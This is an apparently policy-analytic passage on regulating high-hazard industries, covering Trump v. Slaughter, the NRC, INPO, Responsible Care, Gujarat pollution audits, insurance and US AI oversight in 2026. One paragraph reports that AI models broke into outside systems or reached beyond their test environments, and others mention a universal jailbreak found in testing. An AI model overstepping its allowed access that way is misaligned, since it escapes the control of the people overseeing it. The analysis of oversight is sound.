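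The Supreme Court ruled against Slaughter in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026. Six of the nine justices held that Congress could not protect FTC commissioners from being fired by the president without cause, overruling *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), which had allowed such protection. The 1935 court had considered the FTC's work partly legislative and partly judicial, and so outside the president's executive power. Chief Justice John Roberts answered that the FTC now makes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues them for penalties that can reach billions of dollars. He argued that this is carrying out the law, a job the Constitution gives to the president.

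Roberts also argued that the president's power to fire commissioners makes agencies accountable, because voters can remove a president who keeps a bad commissioner, though they can't remove the commissioner directly. If commissioners don't answer to the president, nobody is clearly to blame when they use their power badly. Roberts added that such commissioners had never escaped politics, because officials who don't have to please the president often end up doing what Congress wants.

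This argument is more convincing for failures that voters can see before the next election. If a president pushed the NRC to loosen its rules until American reactors averaged one serious accident a century, the chance of one during a four-year term would still be under 4%. The president would almost certainly leave office with cheaper electricity to take credit for, and a successor might face the accident. Commissioners whom the president can't fire don't answer to voters for rare accidents either, but they gain less from taking the risk.

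Removing the people who run a lax regulator can also make it stricter. A Japanese leader who learned that the nuclear agency was ignoring the danger at Fukushima could have used a power like this to replace the people in charge.

The majority left the Federal Reserve, which sets American interest rates, out of its ruling. Roberts wrote that the Fed may belong to a separate tradition that began with the First and Second Banks of the United States, which early presidents did not fully control. NPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that in a companion case, the court ruled 5–4 that Lisa Cook, a Fed governor whom Trump had tried to dismiss, could keep her job while the lawsuit continues. That decision was narrow because, according to the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*,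 it was based on the administration's failure to let Cook argue her case.

Economists usually defend independent central banks on the grounds that a government can win votes with low interest rates now and leave the inflation to its successor. Governments have much the same temptation to relax safety rules, because the savings come before any accident. In dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor asked why protection should stop at agencies that influence monetary policy. The majority answered by citing history rather than any difference in what politicians might do.

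Sotomayor objected more broadly that Congress and more than a dozen presidents had relied on the 1935 decision to build the modern government. Many of these agencies reserve seats for the opposition party and give their members long, fixed terms. Both safeguards are weak if the president can fire the members. After Trump's dismissals, the five-seat FTC had only two members, both Republicans. Sotomayor feared that presidents would use such agencies to punish enemies and reward friends, but admitted that neither she nor the majority could be certain how the change would turn out. She saw this uncertainty as a reason to leave the choice to Congress and the president.

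Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the majority but shared some of this worry. Congress has let agencies write rules and judge cases as well as enforce the law, perhaps because it thought that presidents would not control them. Gorsuch wrote that a company out of favour with the White House might survive one agency's investigation, but could then face a new rule from a second agency and a prosecution under the rules of a third. He wants the courts to return rule-making to Congress and the judging of cases to judges. That would be a drastic change for high-hazard technologies, because Congress would have to settle far more of the technical detail itself.

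Sotomayor lists the NRC among the agencies that the decision is likely to change. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* concludes that commissions probably lose their for-cause removal protections if they issue binding rules, decide cases and can sue in federal court. The NRC makes binding rules and decides who may run a reactor, so it is likely to lose its protections too.

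Lawyers disagree about how settled this is. In Clark, Cheuk and Farah (2026), *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies*, Joel Eisen of the University of Richmond says no legal doctrine now stops a president from removing members of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees electricity and gas markets. Ari Peskoe of Harvard says the ruling does not explicitly end that commission's protection, so the question may remain open until a president fires a commissioner who then sues. Jody Freeman recalls that the commission resisted Trump's attempts to favour coal in his first term, and strongly doubts it would do so again.

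For nuclear safety, the ruling makes permanent the pressure that the NRC has been under since 2025, when Trump issued his order and dismissed a commissioner. Commissioners can still vote against a reactor that they think is unsafe, but they now have good reason to think they could be fired for it. The NRC's engineers still review each design, the commission has to give reasons, and a court can overturn a decision that the evidence doesn't support. The NRC is therefore more likely to settle close judgements the way the president prefers than to license an obviously unsafe reactor.

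### AI regulation without an AI regulator

The US government acted twice in the summer of 2026 to restrict or delay access to frontier AI models, although it had no agency designed to do this. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that fear of cyberattacks prompted both interventions, the first over Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and the second over OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Anthropic had already decided in April that its most capable model was too dangerous for general release, and had limited it to a small group of organisations that defend against cyberattacks. It widened access in July, after the federal government agreed, according to *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (Gadinis, 2026).

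Axios calls this "improvised regulation". It let officials act within weeks, faster than a new agency writing formal rules could have. But a permanent regulator would normally publish the tests that a model has to pass and let the company appeal. Without published tests and appeals, outsiders can't easily tell whether a model was held back because it was dangerous or because its maker was unpopular. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), expects Congress to look into AI companies' financial ties to the administration, including donations towards a new White House ballroom. This prediction is not evidence that anyone bought an approval.

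The US government has a technical body for AI, but it has been unstable. The Commerce Department set it up as the US AI Safety Institute, and its first director left in February 2025, soon after Trump took office. That June it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and by November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. WilmerHale expects Congress to ask how the center's mission has changed and how recent turnover among its leaders and staff has affected its capacity and independence.

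This center was created to test AI models and develop standards, not to license models. Britain's AI Security Institute is similar. Gadinis notes that it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before launch, found a universal jailbreak and published the result. Such work is valuable, and it requires experts, who may soon leave if a government changes an agency's purpose every year. But both bodies depend on companies to hand over their models voluntarily, and neither can stop a release.

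John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, proposes an office that could block the release of an AI model. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, also favours a federal agency that could block releases from its first day. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to pause development until the country has a new cabinet agency for AI. The Treasury prefers an industry-funded body that would report to a Treasury official.

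The Thune and Sanders plans were still proposals when Gadinis described them in September 2026, and any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse. The Democrats then take over both chambers, having won 256 seats in the House and 55 in the Senate by WilmerHale's count. That should help Sanders, who votes with them, to get a hearing. In September Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and the Democrats' majorities won't be enough to create an agency against his wishes. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 and 67 votes if everyone is present.

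Gadinis objects that each of these plans leaves in charge an official whom the president can fire. Presidents could fire the heads of cabinet agencies long before *Trump v. Slaughter*, but the ruling removed the obvious alternative, a commission with members from both parties and fixed terms, like the one Congress created to regulate nuclear power. A president could now tell an AI agency to approve a supporter's model, delay a critic's, or ignore a danger until after an election. Voters would know to blame the president only if they found out about the interference.

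Congress may still be able to keep investigation independent of the president. Roberts wrote that Congress may create independent agencies to help with its own work, and he distinguished the power to investigate and inform from the power to sue. An AI testing body that reported to Congress and could not block anything might therefore keep members whom the president can't dismiss. An agency under the president would decide on releases, but bad test results would be harder to hide. It is uncertain whether the courts would accept this. Sotomayor's list of agencies at risk includes even the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates accidents and doesn't regulate anyone.

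The European Union's AI Office, which opened in 2024, is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can demand information from the makers of general-purpose models, test the models, and order a company to restrict or withdraw one. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers took effect in August 2026. A developer doesn't need permission to release a model, whereas a nuclear reactor must first be licensed by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

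No single national leader can fire the people who run the AI Office, and EU law forbids commissioners to take instructions from any government. In these respects, the Office has more protection than an American agency can now expect. But it is not independent, because it answers to the Commission's political leaders, who worry about trade disputes with Washington and about Europe falling behind in AI. The Commission has also asked the Office to encourage AI innovation in Europe, so the officials who would have to withdraw a promising European model work alongside colleagues whose job is to help such models succeed.

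## Industry bodies that police their own members

The Fukushima accident hurt companies that had nothing to do with it. Other Japanese power companies' reactors stood idle for years, and German companies had to close eight reactors. A company that can be hurt by a competitor's accident has a reason to care how carefully its competitors work, even if it would normally be glad to see them fail.

On its own, the example company won't spend $10 million a year on the precaution, because it can lose no more than its $1 billion in an accident. But suppose forty such companies each run a plant, and an accident at any one plant would close all forty. If every company takes the precaution, each one's chance of closure falls from about 4% a year to 2%. That reduction is worth about $20 million a year to each company, twice what the precaution costs.

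Each company would do better still if the other thirty-nine paid for the precaution and it didn't, because it would save $10 million a year and add only about $500,000 to its own expected loss. But if all forty companies try to free ride in this way, nobody takes the precaution. An industry body therefore has to make skipping the precaution cost a company more than about $9.5 million a year. *Policing pollution*, a study funded by Australia's Criminology Research Council, similarly suggests that most firms may comply voluntarily only if someone forces the free riders to comply.

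Even a body that solved this problem would require too little precaution, because its members count only their own losses. If the precaution cost $30 million a year, society would still gain, because it prevents $50 million of expected harm at each plant. But each company would pay $30 million to avoid $20 million of its own losses, so a body run by the companies would not require it.

Jennifer Nash found that American trade associations imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public or government distrusted or thought inherently unsafe. Nuclear power and chemicals both fit this description, but their industry bodies turned out very differently.

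### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

After the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979, the Kemeny commission urged the nuclear industry to set and police its own safety standards. By December the power companies had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every American company with a nuclear plant joined. The companies had another reason to watch one another, because American law makes reactor owners help compensate the victims of an accident at any other owner's plant.

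INPO sends teams to inspect each plant, and the teams include staff on loan from other companies. These peers know which shortcuts a tired crew is likely to take, and they bring good ideas back to their own companies. After a visit, INPO presents its findings to the company's top executives. In the 1980s it also rated plants from 1 to 5, with 5 the worst. It kept the ratings from the public, but its president showed chief executives one another's ratings at annual meetings, according to Joseph Rees's 1994 study of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*. The executives who saw that a plant was rated 5 included people whose own businesses it endangered, and the executive responsible for the plant had to sit among them.

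INPO can't fine a company or close a plant, so it relies on others to penalize members that ignore it. The companies' nuclear insurer asked for INPO's evaluation reports as a condition of cover, and the NRC could shut a plant. Rees called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet", and King and Lenox (2000) use the phrase in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* to explain why nuclear companies had so little room to free ride. They add that the industry was small and that government regulation limited competition. A company with a local monopoly lost no customers by helping another run its reactor better.

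### Peach Bottom

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania tested this system of self-policing. Zack Pate, INPO's president, set out the history in a letter of 11 January 1988 to a committee of directors at Philadelphia Electric, which ran the plant. John Austin (1988), the company's president, forwarded the letter to the NRC.

In December 1984 an INPO team found that the plant's performance was declining. It told the two top executives that managers were unwilling to confront poor work, partly because they expected head office to overrule them. INPO left subjective comments like these out of its evaluation reports, so the insurer would not have learned of them from the reports.

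INPO came back early, in December 1985. Pate told the chief executive that standards at the plant were "unacceptably low", and INPO gave the plant a rating of 5. The company's managers were defensive. In March 1986 there was an error with the control rods, which regulate a reactor's power, and Pate complained to the executives that nobody had trained the operators on similar errors at other plants. That summer the NRC criticized the plant's management too. INPO inspected the plant again in October and improved its rating from 5 to 4. In November the NRC's chairman met privately with the chief executive.

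In late 1986 Philadelphia Electric hired six General Electric engineers to join the shifts and make the operators more professional. The operators resented them. The engineers reported the operators' behavior to the company's managers and, when that achieved nothing, to the NRC. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the company to shut the plant down because of reports that operators were sleeping on duty.

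The company's own investigation gathered allegations that nearly every control room operator had slept or been inattentive at some point in the preceding months. Witnesses described video games, rubber-band fights and one occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep.

INPO thought the company was blaming the operators for head office's failings. In September 1987 it gave the plant another 5. In October the chief executive asked, in effect, why INPO was telling him about all these problems when the company had just reorganized. In December the company at first refused to let INPO see the interviews from its investigation.

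Pate then appealed over the executives' heads to the directors, in a letter that called the operators' behaviour "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". He also asked the company to send copies to its insurer, the plant's co-owners and the NRC. Austin forwarded the letter on 29 January and resigned on 3 February. The NRC later fined the company more than it had ever fined a power company before (NRC 1988). The reactors stayed shut for about two years.

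By its own account, INPO noticed the bad management 27 months before the shutdown. Austin's covering letter accepted that the company had responded inadequately to the problems INPO and the NRC found. Yet INPO couldn't make the company change, and it raised the plant's rating less than five months before the NRC closed it. Contractors, rather than INPO, reported that operators were sleeping. INPO took its strongest step, sending its criticisms to the company's directors and the NRC, nine months after the NRC had acted.

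Pate worried that the company's recovery plan added too many outside checks, which he thought would weaken the responsibility of ordinary managers. He also thought the presence of the General Electric engineers had probably made the operators behave worse. He may have been right about the engineers' effect, but without them the NRC might have learned about the sleeping much later.

### What INPO can take credit for

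American reactors became far more reliable after INPO began its work. In 1980 they generated about 56% of the electricity they could have produced by running at full power all year, and by 2000 about 88%. Emergency shutdowns also became much rarer.

INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but nobody can say how much. The NRC tightened its requirements after Three Mile Island, operators gained experience, and Hausman's study suggests that selling reactors to companies that earned market prices helped too. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, note that a programme's effects are generally hard to measure when nearly every company in an industry joins at the same time. Every American nuclear company joined INPO, so there are no similar American companies outside it to compare them with.

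The absence of disasters is even weaker evidence. No American reactor has melted down since 1979, in roughly 4,500 years of combined operation. But at the worldwide rate of about one meltdown per 3,000 years of operation, there would still have been about a one in five chance of no meltdowns. According to King and Lenox, Rees judged INPO highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. That is plausible, but the accident record can't confirm it.

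The main objection to INPO is its secrecy. People living near Peach Bottom had no way of knowing that INPO had given the plant its lowest rating more than a year before it closed. Public Citizen, a consumer group, sued to obtain INPO reports that the NRC held. In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could withhold information that companies had supplied voluntarily and didn't normally make public.

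Defenders of secrecy argue that staff admit more to fellow engineers when their words won't appear in a newspaper, and that companies might fight every bad rating if it could affect their share price. This justifies keeping interviews confidential, but it is a weak reason to keep a 5, the lowest rating, from the neighbours for a year, particularly when the executives who knew about it weren't fixing the problem. An industry body could publish any rating that was still the lowest after a fixed period, which would protect candour at first and still give managers a deadline.

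### Responsible Care

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and industry polls found that most people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another. The industry's American trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, responded with a programme called Responsible Care. Its members ratified the programme in October 1989, and every member had to adopt it.

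The programme had six codes containing more than 100 management practices, from preventing pollution to planning for emergencies. But the codes didn't specify how much pollution a company had to prevent. Each company set its own targets and assessed its own progress once a year. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that ignored the codes, but it had never done so by the time of King and Lenox's study.

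King and Lenox compared members with other American chemical companies, using data on 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They added up each plant's reported releases of 246 toxic chemicals, giving more weight to the more poisonous ones, and compared the total with the amount expected for a plant of that size and type. Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to join. After joining, members reduced their pollution relative to similar plants more slowly than non-members did.

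That difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between the companies. The study therefore gives good reason to doubt that the programme reduced members' pollution, but only weak evidence that it increased it. Members might also have seemed to pollute heavily at first because they reported their releases more carefully. The whole industry's toxicity-weighted pollution fell by nearly half over the period, and King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped by drawing critics' attention to companies that hadn't joined.

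Companies choose whether to join Responsible Care, and one that expects trouble cutting its pollution may join to get help or deflect criticism, which would make the programme look worse than it is. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to correct for this by looking for reasons to join that had nothing to do with the plant they were measuring. For example, local pressure on a plant in New Jersey might lead its owner to join, but it wouldn't directly change how much the owner's plant in Louisiana pollutes. This method fails if a company develops cleaner equipment for one plant and then installs it at the others.

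The final results, published in 2013, covered 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by an average of 15.9% compared with equivalent plants outside the programme. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase offset roughly three and a half years of that decline. The size of the effect is uncertain. An earlier draft, with fewer plants, found an increase of 7% to 9% in air pollution relative to plant size, and only in some of its tests.

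This may be because membership made companies look alike. King and Lenox call this a "smoke screen", because a careless company can display the same logo as a careful one. Membership may have misled government inspectors too. In *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, Li and Khanna (2018) found that members received fewer planned inspections than other companies, and possibly more lenient ones, but they were no less likely to be inspected overall.

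Responsible Care appears to have done much better at preventing accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) studied 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69%. Matching members with similar non-members gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents. The larger estimate assumes that government pressure over pollution affects accidents only by leading companies to join. This is doubtful, since a plant might improve its equipment and training in response to the same pressure.

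Even the smaller estimate implies savings of $180 million a year. *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, by Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, puts total losses from American chemical accidents at $3 billion to $5 billion a year. An explosion injures a company's own workers and stops its production, while most of the harm from routine pollution falls on other people. It is therefore in a company's interest to follow advice on preventing explosions even if nobody enforces it.

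### Outside certification

In 2002 the association announced that members would need certification from independent auditors. By then laws covered 75% of Responsible Care's provisions, up from 13% in 1988, and outsiders gave the programme little credit. Certification became mandatory in 2005, and members had until the end of 2007 to complete their first audits. According to Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), in *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, accredited firms audit a company's headquarters and some of its plants, and the company must renew its certificate every three years. The auditors check whether the company has a system for setting environmental goals and assessing its progress, but they don't require it to keep pollution below any particular level.

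The final version of that study, by Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), covered 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no discernible average effect on members' emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no statistically significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants over the same period. Neither result rules out a small benefit. But certification apparently did little to fix the programme's original weakness, because a company could keep a well-documented system for reducing pollution and still set itself an easy target.

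### When self-policing works

These two cases suggest five conditions for an industry body to work. An accident at one member must threaten the rest, or the others have no reason to interfere. The members must be few enough to watch one another. The body must be able to see how members perform, and penalize those that perform badly. Finally, a public regulator must be able to step in if the body fails. King and Lenox stress these last conditions, and suggest that well-informed outsiders should impose the penalties, since companies might use penalties against their rivals.

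These conditions can conflict. If only five companies of the example's size shared the same fate, the precaution would save each of them $2.5 million a year, so they would agree to skip it. A small group will demand expensive precautions only if its members have a lot to lose.

| Condition | INPO in the 1980s | Responsible Care in the 1990s | Frontier AI companies in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
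| Shared fate | Strong | Moderate, mostly through reputation | Uncertain |
| Few members | A few dozen | More than 100 | Very few in the US, but others abroad |
| Visible performance | Regular inspections by peers | Public emissions data, but self-assessed codes | Outsiders can test released models but see little inside companies |
| Real sanctions | Exposure to the insurer and the NRC | Expulsion, never used | Almost none |
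| Credible public regulator | Yes | Yes, but not enforcing the codes | Not in the US; the EU has new powers |

Frontier AI companies already have an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. In March 2025 all its members signed an agreement to share information, according to the forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The forum's *FMF Information-Sharing* lists what the agreement covers, including capabilities that could cause large-scale harm and weaknesses such as jailbreaks.

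This could help companies fix weaknesses that their models share. But the agreement is voluntary, and the Forum doesn't inspect, rate or punish its members. A brief by the Frontier Model Forum (2026) describes sharing with government as voluntary too, with both sides agreeing on what is useful to share. A company can therefore keep its most embarrassing discovery to itself and ignore what it learns from others. INPO, by contrast, was able to visit Peach Bottom and find that nobody had trained the operators on other plants' mistakes.

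In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models with some safeguards relaxed and published the results. This is the closest AI companies have come to peer inspection, but it was a one-off test of models that were already public. It didn't cover either company's security or how it used unreleased models. As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that AI companies inspect one another regularly.

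*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) describes talks among Google, OpenAI and Anthropic about a standards body that would test advanced models before release. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies intended to set it up without government oversight and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Regular testing would make performance more visible, but the body would still need a way to deal with a member that failed.

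It is also unclear how much an accident at one AI company would hurt the others. A catastrophe involving one model could lead governments to restrict them all. But when the US government intervened in the summer of 2026, it dealt with Anthropic's models and OpenAI's separately. A company may even gain customers when a rival has to hold back a model, which gives it a reason to report the rival's faults, but also to exaggerate them. AI companies compete fiercely, unlike the power companies of the 1980s, so each has good reason to keep the others' engineers out of its offices.

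Sanctions are the weakest part of industry self-regulation. A company expelled from the Frontier Model Forum would lose access to some useful information and suffer some embarrassment, but little else. Stronger penalties could violate competition law, which, as King and Lenox point out, often limits how far companies can punish one another for breaking a collective agreement. These limits help protect smaller competitors, because three leading companies that could block a model's release might also use that power against them.

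Hadfield and Freedman, in *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance*, object that self-regulation has no real enforcement beyond damage to a company's reputation, and that it can weaken political support for binding rules. Freedman runs an organisation that promotes an alternative in which government licenses private verifiers, but the experience of Responsible Care supports both objections. The US government is nevertheless relying on self-regulation for now. In September 2026 it obtained voluntary safety commitments from six companies. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes this as sticking to a self-regulatory framework.

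An American AI industry body that found a member ignoring a serious danger would therefore have no regulator like the NRC to report it to. It could warn the White House or the EU's AI Office, but neither could necessarily stop the company from using the model in its own offices in California.

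## Auditors and insurers paid by the companies they check

A company that doesn't want competitors' engineers in its offices can pay an outside firm to inspect it. Such firms, called third-party auditors, check factories, food, timber and company accounts. The company usually chooses and pays its auditor and can replace it the following year, so an auditor that reports problems may lose a customer.

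Suppose the example company's auditor earns $200,000 a year in profit from the work and can normally expect to keep the client for ten years. By reporting the missing precaution, the auditor could lose $2 million in profit. The auditor therefore has a reason to stay silent even if nobody offers a bribe or mentions the subject. In the earlier example, each dollar the company spent on secret favours was worth only 20 cents to an inspector, but an audit fee is legal, so the auditor gets the full value of the profit.

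Auditors can reply that their reputation keeps them honest, because nobody would pay for a report that nobody believes. That argument is good when a company needs to convince a sceptical lender, but much weaker when the law requires a report and the company just wants a favourable one as cheaply as possible.

### The experiment in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, introduced yearly pollution audits for the plants most likely to pollute. Each plant hired its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure the pollution and send a report to the plant and the state's pollution board. As safeguards, no audit firm could check the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the board could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

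*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes how badly pollution audits worked when plants paid their own auditors. Plants paid an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit, and people in the business said a report could cost as little as 10,000. Proper measurements at a textile factory, the most common type of plant in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees. An auditor who did all the work at the average price would have lost 16,000 rupees, so many evidently didn't. The pollution board thought the reports were too inaccurate to use and barely reviewed them.

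The researchers worked with the board to test a different system at plants around Gujarat's two largest cities, Ahmedabad and Surat. In 2009 they randomly moved 233 plants to the new system for two years and left 240 under the old one. The new system differed in four ways:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per plant from a central pool, which was enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
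- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per plant, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the researchers also sent the checkers to a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors that this might happen.

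| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles that were just within the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat readings of airborne particles in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings, across all pollutants, that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but in the repeat readings 59% did. Only the auditors' readings clustered just below the limit. If plants had been aiming to pollute just less than the law allows, the repeat readings would have clustered there too. Auditors even reported some very clean plants as only just legal, perhaps because making up a plausible number was cheaper than measuring a low one.

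Some audit firms worked under both systems at once. The share of readings they reported as within the limit was 18 percentage points lower under the new system. Firms that had been writing false reports therefore mostly stopped when they were no longer rewarded for it, and the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants under the old system (a standard deviation measures how much readings typically vary). The reduction was mostly in water pollution and came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference, and limiting their influence reduces it to between 0.11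 and 0.14 standard deviations.

The pollution board's penalties explain this pattern. The board threatened to close a plant or cut off its electricity in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was less than one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70% where it was over ten times the limit. Honest audits therefore gave the worst polluters a strong reason to clean up but did little to change the behaviour of the rest. If the board had never punished anyone, more accurate reports would probably have changed nothing.

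The experiment can't show which part of the new system mattered most. Random assignment, pay from the pool and repeat checks all began together, and there were too few plants to test each part separately. The bonus for accuracy came a year later. Auditors' readings at the plants under the new system fell through the first year, then rose sharply when the bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. But the researchers did not randomly choose who got the bonus, so something else could have caused the rise.

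Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depend on one another. Auditors could take the higher fee and still invent the readings if nobody repeated their checks, and a lenient auditor would still attract customers if auditors weren't assigned at random. Their argument is persuasive, so a government that copies only the central pool can't expect the same results.

They estimate, very tentatively, that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300. They also warn that the results might have faded over a longer period, for example if the checkers had started to collude with the auditors.

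### Insurers as inspectors

An insurer also takes the company's money, but it has to pay if there is an accident. Suppose the law made the example company insure itself for the full $100 billion of harm it could cause. A premium that just covered the insurer's expected loss would be $100 million a year without the precaution and $50 million with it. The company would spend $10 million on the precaution to save $50 million, and the insurer would want proof that the precaution was in place. But the business earns only $30 million a year, which is less than even the lower premium, so its owners would probably close it, and that would be better for society.

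Boiler insurance came closest to this ideal. In April 1865 the boilers of the steamboat *Sultana* exploded on the Mississippi and killed more than a thousand people. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company opened the next year. It inspected boilers before insuring them and spent much of its premium income on inspections. American states later accepted insurers' inspections in place of their own. Boilers suited this arrangement because hundreds exploded every year, so insurers could learn which designs and habits were dangerous, and because insurers could afford to cover the damage from most explosions.

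But insurance did not end the explosions. In 1905 a boiler exploded at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. The state responded with compulsory rules for building and running boilers. Without such a law, an owner could keep using a bad boiler even after an insurer refused to cover it.

Insurance works less well for catastrophes, because an insurer cares only about the losses it has agreed to pay. In the example, the precaution halves a 1 in 1,000 risk, so it is worth $10 million a year to an insurer only if the policy covers at least $20 billion. American reactor owners must buy $500 million of private liability insurance for each site. If the example company had that much cover, the precaution would save its insurer only $250,000 a year.

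Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 because private insurers would not cover the worst reactor accidents. The act makes all reactor owners share the bill above $500 million. Together they would pay up to about $16 billion. At the example's odds, the precaution would save the owners and the insurer a combined $8 million a year, which is still less than it costs. Congress would have to decide who paid for any harm above the cap, and no owner pays a premium for that part of the risk.

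Removing the cap on liability doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Japanese law set no limit on what TEPCO owed after an accident, but it required only 120 billion yen (less than $2 billion) of financial cover for each site. After Fukushima, the government provided the money that kept TEPCO in business while it compensated victims. A company that expects such a rescue has less to fear from an accident, and so do its lenders and insurers.

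Rare accidents also make it hard for an insurer to know what to charge. If it covers forty plants like the example company's, it can expect one accident every 25 years, and it would need centuries of claims to tell whether a precaution halves the risk. A manager there who wins customers by charging too little and demanding few precautions has an 89% chance of getting through three years without an accident. An insurer can also be judgment-proof. One that has $5 billion but promises to pay $100 billion has little more reason to worry about the last $95 billion than the company did.

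AI insurers face both kinds of risk. Insuring an AI agent that promises customers refunds it shouldn't is a bit like insuring a boiler, because such mistakes are common and affordable, and an insurer can learn from them. Some insurers already combine cover with inspection. AIUC, a company that certifies and insures AI agents, has joined with the American accountants' institute to offer audits that include new technical tests every quarter, according to Desai's *Schellman CEO*, a Fortune article discussed below. But a weakness in one widely used model could cause losses for thousands of policyholders on the same day, and no insurer could pay for a $10 trillion catastrophe. Insurers may therefore make ordinary AI products much safer but have little influence over the worst risks.

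### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the two-page document followed several cases in which AI models had broken into outside systems or reached beyond their test environments.

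The accord asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of protection. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes most of the wording. First, each company must monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical threats, and ensure the models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Second, an internal team must check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems. Third, the company must work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess the same controls. Fourth, an independent committee of the company's board must receive reports from both the internal team and the external auditor or evaluator, and make sure the company deals with their findings.

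The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The four steps are voluntary for now, but the accord leaves open whether they could later become law. Trump called them "morally binding" and said that about ten people would serve on a committee to oversee the arrangement, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

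The September accord had no deadlines, but in December the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Stan (2026) lists the deadlines in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
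| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have independent directors meet as a committee and check that it is keeping its promises |

A company can meet the auditing deadline by signing a contract on December 31. Stan notes that the auditor has no deadline for finishing. According to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign Safety Pact With No Teeth* (2026), there is also no penalty for a company that breaks its promises and no duty to publish the results.

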